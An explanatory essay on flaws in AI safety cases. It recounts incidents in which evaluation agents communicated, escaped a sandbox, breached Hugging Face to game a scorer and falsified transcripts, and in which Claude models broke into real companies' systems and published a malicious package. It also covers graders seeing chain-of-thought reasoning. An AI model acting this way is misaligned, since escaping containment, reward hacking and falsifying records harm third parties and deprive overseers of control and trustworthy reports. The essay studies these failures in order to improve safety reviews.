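In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a benchmark of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It ran the tests without some of the safeguards on its public products, because those safeguards would have hidden the models' full abilities. To keep the tests safe, it relied on a sandbox that was supposed to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

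This was a false premise. OpenAI had considered unauthorised network access and had tested and validated the sandbox. But a shared service that supplied the agents with software packages had unknown security flaws, and the agents found them.

With the usual safeguards off, the safety argument depended almost entirely on the sandbox. OpenAI later found that a model's rate of tampering with infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software. OpenAI had gone without this additional barrier, which might have cut the risk by a factor of 100, because it believed the sandbox would hold.

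#### Six weeks of warnings

The premise had already failed by late May. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, the agents first messaged each other on 12 May and first reached the internet through the package service on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this at about that time. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised the responders that they didn't need to stop it. After the package service crashed in early July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

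Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) attributes the failure to signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Anyone looking on 7 July for recent evidence that the sandbox worked could have found a record showing that it didn't.

Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor, gives a different diagnosis in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026). He thinks OpenAI relied on an assessment of the model's intent made at the start of the test, although a model can gain new abilities during a long task. If he is right, the safety argument also went out of scope during the test. The record of warnings suggests a simpler problem, that the environment wasn't isolated even at the start.

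#### Agents that were supposed to be separate

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Together the agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have.

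An estimate that treats each agent as a separate trial is unreliable if the agents can communicate. Suppose, using made-up figures, that an agent working alone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. If 10,000 agents run separately, the chance that at least one escapes is about 63%, but the rest stay inside. If they can exchange messages, the first to find a way out can tell all the others how to escape. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the shared package service connected them much as the shared inlet pipe connected the relief valves.

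The agents were mainly trying to pass the test. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which were impossible. Those 198 tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Many agents had already obtained an answer by cheating, but expected an automated scorer to check how they had got it. They broke into Hugging Face largely to find clues about that scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the attack gained them nothing.

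#### Harm, and what ended it

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

OpenAI's safety reasoning included almost none of the things that limited the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Many of the agents had stopped running the day before, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Some agents declined to take part, but 533 had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of those quickly joined in. The OpenAI alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended.

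The three researchers who conducted the outside investigation spent only six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could cover and could redact non-public information. The scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the security breach. The researchers also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of some of its own actions. The falsifications found were small tests, but a more careful one would have been harder to spot. A future safety case that cites transcripts as evidence will need a separate reason to trust those transcripts.

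### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for about three months.

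Because of a misunderstanding, Anthropic and the outside partner that provided the test environments did not realise that the machines had internet access. The models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environments.

Anthropic passed the same false premise on to the models by telling them in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A model that came across a real company's systems therefore had some reason to think those systems were part of the exercise. One false statement weakened two barriers, the sealed environment and the model's own restraint. The sensor fault in the 737 MAX similarly both created the danger and distracted the pilots.

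The three models responded differently once there were signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** took credentials from a company and gained access to several hundred rows of its production data. In all four of its runs it recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on a public registry. It had noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. The package ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from there to get further into that company's infrastructure.
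- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't detected the intrusions. Anthropic thinks the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, but, like OpenAI, it had left them off because it assumed the tests were contained.

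Accident records rarely include the harmless cases, so Anthropic's count of test runs is useful. Six of the 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. The rate may be higher among runs where the premise was false, because many runs may have had no open connection. If only 1,000 had one, the rate among them would be about 1 in 167. Four of the six runs came from the same test and hit the same company, so they are closer to one event than to four.

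### Reasoning text that the graders could see

Some safety arguments rely on a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. If a model is planning something harmful, it will often write the plan there, and a monitor can catch it. This works only if training hasn't taught the model to make the text look harmless. If the AI models that score its work during training can see the text and penalize harmful plans, the model may learn to carry out those plans without writing them down.

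OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally been able to see the chain of thought during part of the training of some recent models. The premise that nobody had graded the reasoning was therefore false, although Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, and "RL" for reinforcement learning, which is training by reward.)

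An implementation error in the training system caused this, not a calculation error. It could have changed the model, much as setting the wrong opening pressure changes how a relief valve behaves. Repeating the calculations in a safety case would never reveal it. OpenAI found the problem with an automated system it had built.

No one has reported any harm from it. OpenAI offered evidence that the chain of thought was still informative, and the Hugging Face incident gives some independent support. Agents in that incident wrote openly about breaking the rules, and even those inclined to falsify their transcripts showed little sign of disguising their reasoning. This is good evidence about those agents, but weaker evidence about a model whose reasoning looks clean, because that model may be well behaved or may have learned what to leave out.

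The damage to a safety argument depends on how much the argument relies on the model's chain of thought. Anthropic made the same mistake, and graders could see the reasoning in 8% of training episodes for three of its models, according to Redwood's review. Redwood Research's earlier post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on reading the chain of thought, so the error only slightly weakened the report's argument. The same post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, but that praise turned out to be premature, which shows how hard it is for outsiders to check a premise about training.

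### METR's calculation error

METR made a calculation error that was more like an ordinary slip. It estimates AI models' 50% time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model should succeed half the time. According to the update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR corrected the error on 3 March 2026, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

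METR (2026) explains the error. The method fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. The fitting should choose the h and β that best explain the results. METR's code also subtracted a penalty based on β², which favoured shallower curves. For the strongest models, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task, so their horizons came out too long.

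This is a calculation error by the practical test, because a second analyst who fitted the curve as just described would have got the lower number. Rerunning METR's code, however, would have repeated the mistake.

A 20% cut means that the old figure was 1.25 times too high. That is small beside the other uncertainties:

- The choice of tasks often leaves an uncertainty of a factor of 2 in either direction.
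- Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduces the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, from about 12 hours to about 7.
- Errors in the estimated task lengths may have inflated the same model's horizon enough that correcting them would cut it by 25% to 40%.

A factor of 1.25 is also small compared with the pace of progress. In January, METR (2026) put the growth in time horizons at about sixfold in nine months. At that rate, growth by a factor of 1.25 takes about five weeks.

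No safety conclusion appears to have depended on the error. METR prioritizes evaluations that people use to assess the risks of autonomous AI, so the figures could affect those assessments, but METR doesn't mention any changed decision in its account of the correction. The error also overstated the 50% horizon, which made it cautious. If an inability argument required a horizon below 14 hours, a model would have failed that requirement at an uncorrected 15 hours and met it at the corrected 12.

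The error generally had the opposite effect on 80% time horizons, the task lengths at which models should succeed 80% of the time, making models look less capable. An argument with a thin margin could therefore have passed when it should have failed. An argument that relied on time horizons would now have a bigger problem with scope, because METR has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

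### How far the cases reveal the conditional risk

The calculation error did no known harm, which fits the ordering from the pressure vessel example. But the omitted hazard in the long-running model did much less harm than the false premises about isolation. The amount of harm depended on what protection remained after each assumption failed.

| Assumption that failed | What limited the harm | Part of the plan? |
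|---|---|---|
| Tests had covered the long-running model's failures | Few users, close monitoring and the ability to pause | Yes |
| OpenAI's sandbox isolated its agents | Hugging Face cut them off, and many runs had already ended | No |
| Anthropic's tests had no internet access | The registry removed the package, and one model stopped itself | Mostly no |
| Graders never saw the reasoning text | The text apparently stayed informative | No |
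| METR's code fitted the intended curve | The stated uncertainty was much larger than the error | Yes |

None of these failures was a catastrophe, but that is very little evidence of how often such failures would lead to one. If the four failures other than METR's error were a random sample, and each had a 53% chance of leading to catastrophe, there would still be about a 5% chance that none did. A statistician could therefore rule out, with about 95% confidence, only risks above roughly 53% per failure.

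The sample isn't random either. Developers have little reason to report a wrong assumption that made no difference, which makes flaws look more dangerous than they are. A developer might also keep quiet about a breach that no outsider noticed, which would make flaws look safer. OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion, and Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure. Without Hugging Face's detection, both sets of incidents might have stayed hidden for longer.

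The results also depended on the models' abilities and aims. The Claude models got in through weak passwords and other basic faults, and OpenAI's agents were trying to get a better score. A more capable model with a more harmful aim could do far more damage if the same premise were false.

Greater capability might help in one respect, since only the newest of Anthropic's three models stopped. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison. One of the outside investigators, writing personally for Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. That is a judgement about future models, which the attack can support only indirectly.

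The cases do show that assumptions like these fail in practice, at more than one leading developer. A reviewer now needs recent evidence from the test environment before treating a claim such as "the test environment is isolated" as almost certainly true.

### What OpenAI changed

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and it put its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes stricter isolation, the removal of shared services that might be vulnerable, and much wider monitoring. If responders can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

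This changes the safety argument from "the agents can't get out" to "if they get out, someone will stop them in time". OpenAI tested the new claim by replaying the July incident. Business Today reports that in the replay, the expanded monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from that incident, so they would probably be worse at catching something new. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June the responders let the test continue.

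A fairer test came in September, when a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfiguration. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The response was much faster than in July, but the sandbox had failed again, through a different weakness, after OpenAI had strengthened its defences. Researchers had already warned that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). By November, OpenAI was also saying that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone.

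OpenAI's training guidelines of 29 September address several of the failed assumptions. The Indian Express reports that they recommend hiding the chain of thought from automated graders, storing transcripts where agents can't alter them, and attacking every service a model could access during training to find the service's weaknesses. OpenAI presents the guidelines as a step towards safety cases for training.

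The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. They don't cover internal deployment, where the long-running model misbehaved, or evaluations, where the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI's expanded monitoring provides some protection during evaluations and internal use of its coding agent, but a safety case for training would not show that this protection is enough.

The monitoring also depends partly on reading the chain of thought. Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, and reviewer models examine its actions, but OpenAI now also relies on readable reasoning to catch agents that escape. If OpenAI accidentally exposed the chain of thought to graders again, the mistake would probably damage its safety argument more than it did the first time.

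## Putting figures on an AI safety case and choosing what to repair

Suppose an AI developer wants to use a coding agent internally for a year, and its safety case puts the risk of a catastrophe in that year at 1 in 100,000. A reviewer thinks the case is probably sound, but wants to know how much risk a flaw could add and which repair the developer should make first.

The reviewer's estimates below are all fictional. The reviewer assumes that the case contains at most one flaw, so the chances of the different kinds of flaw can be added.

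| Kind of flaw | Example | Chance of the flaw | Chance of catastrophe given the flaw | Contribution, in chances per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation error | An analyst miscopies a test score | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| False premise | The sandbox has a route to the internet | 5% | 1% | 500 |
| Invalid inference | The developer treats two monitors as independent, but both read the same log | 5% | 0.5% | 250 |
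| Omitted hazard | Nobody considered that the agent might manipulate staff | 5% | 2% | 1,000 |
| Wrong scope | A team gives the agent new tools and keeps the old safety case | 3% | 1% | 300 |
| No flaw | | 81% | 1 in 100,000 | 8 |

The total is 2,059 in a million, or about 0.2%, which is roughly 200 times the developer's figure. Halving the chance of an omitted hazard would lower the total by 500 in a million, compared with 0.5 in a million for halving the chance of a calculation error.

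The comparison should also account for effort. If a recalculation takes half a day and a hazard search takes 80 days (roughly the time spent on the external review of DeepMind's safety case), the search takes 160 times as long but still removes about six times as much risk per day of work.

### Which conclusions survive other figures

Nobody could show that 2% is a better estimate for omitted hazards than 0.5% or 5%. The reviewer can still change the inputs to see which conclusions depend on such choices.

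The conclusion that the developer's stated risk is too low holds even if the estimates are far off. If all ten estimates for the five kinds of flaw were three times too high, the total risk would be about 0.024%, or 24 times the developer's figure. If they were all ten times too high, it would be 0.003%, still three times the developer's figure. If they were all three times too low, it would be about 1.8%.

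The low rank of calculation errors is nearly as robust, but the top rank of omitted hazards isn't. Suppose that each estimate could be wrong by a factor of about 3 in either direction, using the log-normal spread from the pressure vessel example. Comparing two kinds of flaw involves four estimates, so the ratio of their contributions has a standard deviation of one full power of ten. The chance that omitted hazards really contribute more than another kind is then

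Φ(log₁₀ r)

where r is the ratio of the two contributions in the table. For calculation errors r is 1,000, and the chance is 99.9%. For false premises r is only 2, and the chance is 62%, not much better than a coin toss. If the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of 10, the two chances fall to 93% and 56%.

So the reviewer has good reason to spend the next month on something other than arithmetic, but little reason to spend all of it searching for hazards and none of it testing premises.

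An error that changes the system is the main exception. If an engineer mistypes a monitor's alarm threshold, the conditional catastrophe risk could be far above 1 in 10,000. If it were 10%, calculation errors would contribute as much as omitted hazards. The reviewer should therefore list separately any numbers used to configure the agent or its controls.

### The case against such figures

The table needs a chance that the argument is sound, and the 2025 study of confidence by Barrett and colleagues shows how hard it is to justify a high one. They used the seven-day shutdown branch of their hypothetical cyber case. It has seven components: evidence for each of the three stages, a condition that makes each piece of evidence relevant, and the condition that there is no delay between stages. All seven have to hold. If they are independent and the reviewer has the same confidence p in each, confidence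 in the claim is p⁷, and

p⁷ = 0.95 gives p ≈ 0.993

So 95% confidence in this one branch requires about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. A more cautious method, which doesn't assume independence, adds up the doubts about all seven. The result is almost the same, because 5% divided by seven is about 0.7%.

Barrett and colleagues also tried less demanding figures, with confidence in each component ranging from 60% to 90%. Multiplying these figures gave an overall confidence of 17%. The doubts added up to more than 100%, which leaves a guaranteed confidence of zero. The researchers expect 99.3% confidence to be extremely hard to reach for claims about future events, and a complete safety case has many more components. With 100 components, 95% confidence overall would require about 99.95% in each.

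Such calculations can also penalise careful work, because an author who spells out a previously implicit condition adds another number below 1 to the product. The calculated confidence then falls even though the argument is easier to check. A confidence of 95% would still be too low for the coding agent. If the remaining 5% carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, it would add a risk of 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times the risk the developer claims.

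Somebody also has to supply the numbers for the components. In the Delphi method, a panel of experts makes estimates and revises them. Barrett and colleagues tested a version that uses language models instead of experts. Other people can rerun a panel of models, which is an advantage over a private judgement. But models with similar training may share blind spots, and rerunning the panel would then repeat their mistakes. Practitioners seem unconvinced by quantitative methods. Of 19 interviewed in a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 viewed these methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

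#### Methods that give implausible answers

Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016), examined 12 published techniques for this kind of calculation in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They reproduced the original examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results still made sense. They found implausible results for nine of the 12.

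One of Graydon and Holloway's examples is an argument that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B and because the list of hazards is complete. When they cut confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01%, the confidence in safety that the technique calculated fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Anyone who relied on the technique would conclude that it hardly matters whether the list is complete.

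Techniques that take averages can also give a higher result just because a claim has been split up. If an argument has two supporting claims, with confidence of 95% and 50%, the average is 72.5%. Splitting the stronger claim into ten smaller ones, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%, although nobody has learned anything new about the weak claim.

Graydon and Holloway found that the inventors of these techniques usually offered a plausible example instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study. They concluded that the techniques need more validation before anyone uses them to decide whether a critical system is safe enough. They worried that a decision-maker might trust a worthless number because the calculation looks rigorous.

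#### Figures that people can adjust

Gohar and colleagues warn that people can manipulate confidence figures to look rigorous, and this would be easy to do for the coding agent. Suppose the developer's limit is a total risk of 1 in 10,000. The reviewer's total is about 20 times that, but if somebody divides all ten estimates by five, the total falls to about 9 in 100,000 and the agent passes. The reduced estimates, such as a 1% chance of a false premise and a 0.4% chance of catastrophe from an omitted hazard, don't sound absurd, and there is no record of similar systems to show that they are wrong.

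The risk limit in a safety case can lack a good basis. In their RobotCorp exercise, Barrett and colleagues aimed for a total risk below 1 in 10,000. They hadn't derived this target or assessed how confident anyone could be of meeting it, and they listed this as an open defeater.

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case chose not to use numbers. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the test results overlapped too much to treat as independent, and the main disagreement was about whether the tests measured the right abilities. A more precise calculation would not have settled that. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence said that doing so helped them examine it from different angles, but they didn't find the results directly useful.

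### What figures can still do

Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method that Barrett and colleagues applied, have since accepted part of the criticism. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts as a general approach, because both give very low results almost regardless of how the argument works. They still think multiplication is right for the seven-day claim, since every stage of the response has to succeed. Their change of mind therefore doesn't affect the 99.3% result, though that result doesn't apply to arguments in which one line of support can make up for another.

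They also answer the hazard list example by multiplying confidence in the handling of the listed hazards, 90% in the example, by confidence that the list is complete. The result is 89.9% if confidence in the list is 99.9%, and 76.5% if it is 85%. They require a sound argument before calculating anything, so they would reject one with 0.01% confidence in the list. This removes the implausible result, but it isn't the controlled test that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

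Avoiding numbers has its own dangers, because both words and numbers can mislead if nobody asks what they mean and what they are based on. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, before which officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. They also note that before the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, engineers had serious concerns about its seals, while managers relied on numerical estimates that were far too optimistic.

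Giving a range instead of a single figure is one way to answer the objection of false precision. For the coding agent, changing every estimate by a factor of 3 gave a total between 0.024% and 1.8%. The range is wide, but all of it lies above the limit of 0.01% (1 in 10,000), so the decision is the same anywhere in it. If the limit fell inside the range, the reviewer would know that the decision rested on guesses.

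Rankings demand even less of the reviewer, who only has to compare one flaw with another. An error that affects every estimate equally doesn't change the order. But the order is less reliable when entries are close, as the comparison between omitted hazards and false premises showed, so it makes sense to treat close entries as ties.

The third reply is to calculate a threshold for the conditional catastrophe risk, as Ord and colleagues did for the Large Hadron Collider. The reviewer of the coding agent thinks there is a 19% chance of some flaw. To keep the total below 1 in 10,000, the average conditional risk must satisfy

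0.81 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.19 × P(X|F) ≤ 10⁻⁴

which means that P(X|F) can be at most about 1 in 2,000. The average in the table is about 1 in 90. The developer then has to explain why a typical flaw would lead to catastrophe less than once in 2,000 cases, for example by naming the barriers that would remain. Unlike a request for the exact risk, this is a question that an engineer can make progress on.

Bloomfield and Rushby also combine confidence with risk, using a formula of the same form as the one from Ord and colleagues.

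Written reasons make the figures harder to manipulate, whichever approach the reviewer takes. Gohar and colleagues recommend recording each defeater's severity, the reason for including it and the assumptions behind that judgement, especially when somebody dismisses the defeater. If the chance of an open sandbox drops from 5% to 1%, a later reader should be able to find the test that justified the change.

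### Repairs for each kind of flaw

A second analyst can catch most calculation errors by redoing the calculation from the raw data and the written method. Rerunning the original code isn't enough, because it would have reproduced METR's mistake about time horizons.

#### Testing premises

A premise that might be false should be tested directly, under conditions that could expose it. If the safety case relies on a sealed sandbox, someone should try to escape it shortly before the agent starts work, and again after every change to the services the agent can reach.

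The choice of test matters more than the number of tests. Barrett and colleagues give a formula for how much a second piece of evidence, E₂, adds to a first, E₁, in support of a claim C:

P(C|E₁,E₂) / P(C|E₁) = P(E₂|C,E₁) / P(E₂|E₁)

A second result strongly supports a claim when, given the first result, it would be likely if the claim were true and unlikely if it were false. Suppose a successful drill has made a reviewer 80% confident that staff can shut the agent down in time. Repeating the same drill would succeed 99% of the time if the claim is true and 95% if it is false, because everyone now knows the routine. A second success therefore raises confidence only to 81%. An unannounced drill during a busy week might succeed 95% of the time if the claim is true and 30% if it is false, so a success would raise confidence to 93%.

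#### Searching for hazards separately

People who haven't seen the developer's list of hazards are best placed to look for ones it omits. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers work out their own routes to harm and then compare them with the developer's. It also suggests that each reviewer start alone, so that the group doesn't settle on the first ideas anyone mentions.

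Keeping the searches separate also allows an estimate of how many hazards both groups missed, as with the overlapping lists of fallacies from Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers. If the developer lists 12 serious hazards for the coding agent, the outsiders list 10, and 6 are on both lists, there may be about 20 in all, including 4 that neither group found. If the outsiders had read the developer's list first, the overlap would be almost useless for estimating how many were missing.

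Barrett and colleagues suggest three rounds of challenge: one within the team that writes the safety case, one by colleagues who didn't work on it, and one by outsiders. For the team's own round, they recommend a "pre-mortem", in which people imagine that the safety case has failed and ask why it most likely failed. They report that outside reviewers of a missile defence system discovered that it could launch a missile by accident. Someone involved in the review partly credited the outsiders' different mindset, since they weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

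#### Setting an expiry date and other limits

Clear limits help prevent wrong scope. The safety case for the coding agent should name the model, its tools, its permissions and the teams that may use it, and give an expiry date for the case. The date alone isn't enough, because a new memory feature could change what the agent can do before then.

DeepMind's safety policy shows why a safety case needs other conditions for ending early. The company sets alert thresholds below the ability levels it considers critical. If a model doesn't reach the alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular test won't reach the critical level. The external reviewers wanted the safety case to explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid. For the coding agent, such a trigger might be the agent successfully hiding an action from a monitor, even if the action is harmless.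 A person or program with the power to suspend the agent has to watch for the trigger.

#### Adding a second argument

An invalid inference is harder to repair with more evidence, because better evidence for the premises doesn't make the conclusion follow from them. A second argument can help if it reaches the same conclusion from different premises by different reasoning. For example, the developer could combine an argument that the agent lacks a dangerous ability with an argument that the company's controls would hold even if the agent had it.

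### How layered arguments reduce the remaining risk

The safety argument for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider is a good example of this approach. Some physicists thought the collider might produce microscopic black holes, and critics feared that one could swallow the Earth. Ord and colleagues describe the answer that Giddings and Mangano gave as three arguments, each of which matters only if the earlier ones fail:

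1. **The black holes would disappear.** Several different physical theories imply that such small black holes would decay almost at once.
2. **Stable ones would keep their electric charge.** Cosmic rays would also produce black holes, and charged ones would be likely to stop inside the Earth, which has survived. A collider could therefore be more dangerous than nature only if its black holes quickly lost their charge. Current physics suggests that black holes unable to decay would also be unable to do this.
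3. **Stable, neutral ones would grow slowly.** In some theories with extra dimensions, a black hole would need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it. In theories where it would grow quickly, cosmic rays would also have created black holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, two types of very dense star. Astronomers see such stars that are far too old for this to be true.

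Giddings and Mangano didn't calculate a probability of disaster. With invented figures, suppose that each argument has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. The general formula is

P(all three fail) = P(¬A₁) × P(¬A₂|¬A₁) × P(¬A₃|¬A₁,¬A₂)

where ¬A₁ means that the first argument fails, and so on. The later terms may be much larger than 1 in 100. If black holes didn't decay, physicists would have misunderstood something important about gravity, so their reasoning about electric charge would also be less reliable. If the second term were 1 in 10 and the third were 1 in 5, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in 5,000. That is 200 times as high as the independent figure, but still 50 times lower than the chance that the first argument fails.

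#### A shared premise

Layers lose most of their value if they rest on the same assumption. Suppose all three arguments depend on an assumption that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false. The chance that they all fail is then slightly above 1 in 1,000, however reliable they are otherwise, and adding more arguments that used the same assumption wouldn't lower it. The second and third arguments about black holes both assume that cosmic rays produce the same black holes as the collider. The argument that black holes decay doesn't need that assumption, which is a large part of its value.

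Bloomfield and Rushby work through a similar problem in software. A developer wants to show that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning leftover code that should never run but might after a fault. Testing gives 95% confidence and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. But if the developer is only 90% confident that the methods are different enough and adequate together, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get about 89.5%, less than testing gives alone.

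Their result makes sense if the doubt is about a shared premise whose failure would ruin both methods. It is too pessimistic if the doubt is only that both methods detect the same faults. Then the developer would still have 95% confidence from testing, and the overall figure would be 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. So the reviewer needs to find out what the methods share before deciding how much confidence a second one adds.

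In DeepMind's case, another ability test would be a weak third layer, because the model could fail it on purpose too. An argument about controls would be stronger if the developer tested those controls as though the model were capable and uncooperative.

#### An omission

A hazard that a safety case omits can still cause harm even if every layer of argument in the case is true. Even if all three of Giddings and Mangano's arguments were perfect, a reader would learn nothing from them about strangelets. Similarly, a developer could give three excellent arguments that its agent won't deceive anyone but leave out the risk that the agent misunderstands an instruction and deletes the wrong data.

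Suppose the coding agent's safety case gains a second argument, which covers the hazards on the developer's list and would still hold in nine out of ten cases where a false premise or an invalid inference ruins the original. The risk from those two kinds of flaw would fall from 750 chances in a million to 75. Omitted hazards and wrong scope would contribute as much as before, so the total would fall by only about a third.

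### Barriers that work whatever the cause

Some barriers limit harm even if no one has predicted what will go wrong. The developer could give the agent access to only a small part of the company's systems, keep backups the agent can't alter, and make sure staff can shut it down quickly. OpenAI added monitoring and rapid pauses to its sandboxes after the Hugging Face incident.

If such a barrier stopped nine in ten catastrophes regardless of their cause, the total for the coding agent would fall from 2,059 to 206 in a million. A hazard search that eliminated every omission would leave about 1,060. A barrier that stopped half of the catastrophes would do slightly better than that search, because it would also stop some of those caused by false premises, invalid inferences and wrong scope.

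Barrett and colleagues saw this effect in the RobotCorp exercise. Many defeaters would have been fatal to an argument based only on the agent's inability to do harm, but they mattered less once the company also relied on controls.

However, no barrier works against everything. An agent that manipulates staff might persuade them to restore its access or ignore an alarm. Suppose the new barrier stops nine in ten catastrophes from the other kinds of flaw but only half of those from omitted hazards. The total risk is then about 606 in a million, and omitted hazards account for 83% of it, compared with 49% before. A hazard search is therefore still worthwhile once the barrier is in place, and the searchers should concentrate on ways around it.

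It can also be hard to show that a barrier works against unknown threats, such as the new types of cyberattack that Barrett and colleagues discuss. A developer can't test an AI system's ability to carry out attacks that nobody has thought of, so the safety case relies on detecting them after release. But it will also be uncertain whether detection works, and assessing the resulting risk requires some idea of what the attacks are. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A company doesn't need to know what might destroy its systems to test whether it can restore them within a day.

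### Which doubts to investigate first

A developer rarely has time to investigate every doubt at once. Under Barrett and colleagues' method, the top-level claim remains unsupported until someone has resolved each defeater or accepted it as a remaining risk. The order of investigation still matters because it affects how soon the developer discovers a fatal problem. If the system is already in use, finding the problem later prolongs exposure to the danger.

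They propose dealing first with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, and then with those that could force major changes to the argument or the system. An early redesign can make later questions irrelevant, whereas a late one can waste tests that people have already finished. The remaining defeaters get a score:

score = (probability + impact) / effort

Here, probability is the chance that the defeater is right, impact is how much refuting it would raise confidence in the top-level claim, and effort is a relative estimate of the work involved. Each runs from 0 to 1, and a team can weight them differently.

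The example compares two doubts about the seven-day shutdown claim. The first is that novel attacks have sometimes gone unnoticed for weeks. This doubt has a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6, so it scores 1.38. The second is that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown protocol. It has a probability of 0.65, an impact of 0.03 and an effort of 0.8, so it scores 0.85. The team would investigate the undetected attacks first.

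The formula has two weaknesses for anyone worried about catastrophe. It adds probability and impact, so a doubt that is very likely to be right can score highly even if it hardly matters. Barrett and colleagues point out that the impacts in their example are about ten times smaller than the probabilities, and advise teams to check how much the weights affect the result. The impact also measures confidence in the claim, not the harm that would follow if the claim were false.

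For the coding agent, this could put a calculation error ahead of a false premise. Ruling out a calculation error would raise the reviewer's confidence that the case is sound by 1 percentage point, and ruling out a false premise would raise it by 5. If the efforts are 0.1 and 0.8, the scores are

- calculation error: (0.01 + 0.01) / 0.1 = 0.2
- false premise: (0.05 + 0.05) / 0.8 = 0.125

A score based on catastrophe risk would instead be

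P(F) × P(X|F) × share of that risk the repair removes / effort

If each repair would remove the same share of the risk its flaw leaves, checking the premise would reduce risk about 60 times as much per unit of effort as checking the calculation. Under Barrett and colleagues' rules, addressing an omitted hazard would usually come before both, because the omission breaks the step from "we have dealt with these hazards" to "the system is safe".

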